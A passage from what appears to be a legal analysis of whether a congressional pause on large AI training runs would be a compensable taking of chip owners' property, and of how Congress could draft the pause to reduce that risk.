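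The result is least certain for a pause with no end date, because a court could not assume that the restricted use would return while the chips were still valuable. If the ban lasted for the chips' whole five-year life, an owner that recovered 80 percent of its income would lose 20 percent of the chips' value. That is slightly more than the 18 percent loss in *CCA Associates* and far less than the 75 percent loss that Brennan cited in *Penn Central*, so most chip owners would probably still lose their claims. The company with only an interrupted training run would have a real chance of winning, and owners of equipment that was useless for other work might too.

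### How Congress could reduce the risk

An end date would help the government most, because it would limit the loss and make it easier to measure. Congress could set a 12-month pause and allow an extension only after an agency published new findings. Repeated extensions without progress would weaken the government's defense. If Congress preferred to end the pause when safety standards were ready, it could give the agency a deadline for writing them.

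A hardship exception would remove some of the most sympathetic claims. The law could let a company finish a nearly complete training run, or continue one under close supervision. But each exception would allow some of the training that Congress thought dangerous, and inconsistent decisions would give rejected applicants evidence of unfair treatment.

Congress should define the ban by the amount of computation or another measure of risk, not by company name. It should also be careful about exempting the training of models for the military. An exemption could be justified if the exempt projects had much better security, but otherwise owners would ask why the same training was too dangerous only when private companies did it for themselves. If the pause freed chips for the exempt projects, owners could also cite Harlan's dissent in the gold-mine case.

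Finally, the statute could create a procedure for paying owners with unusually large losses. Musser recommends such procedures for AI disclosure rules and points to *Monsanto*, in which the Supreme Court required Monsanto to use the challenged statute's arbitration system before bringing a Tucker Act claim. Under that system, competitors who relied on Monsanto's data were supposed to pay for it. A training pause would have no similar private beneficiaries, so Congress would have to provide the money. Congress could not use the procedure to cap the compensation the Constitution requires, but even partial payments would reduce an owner's loss and make a taking harder to prove.
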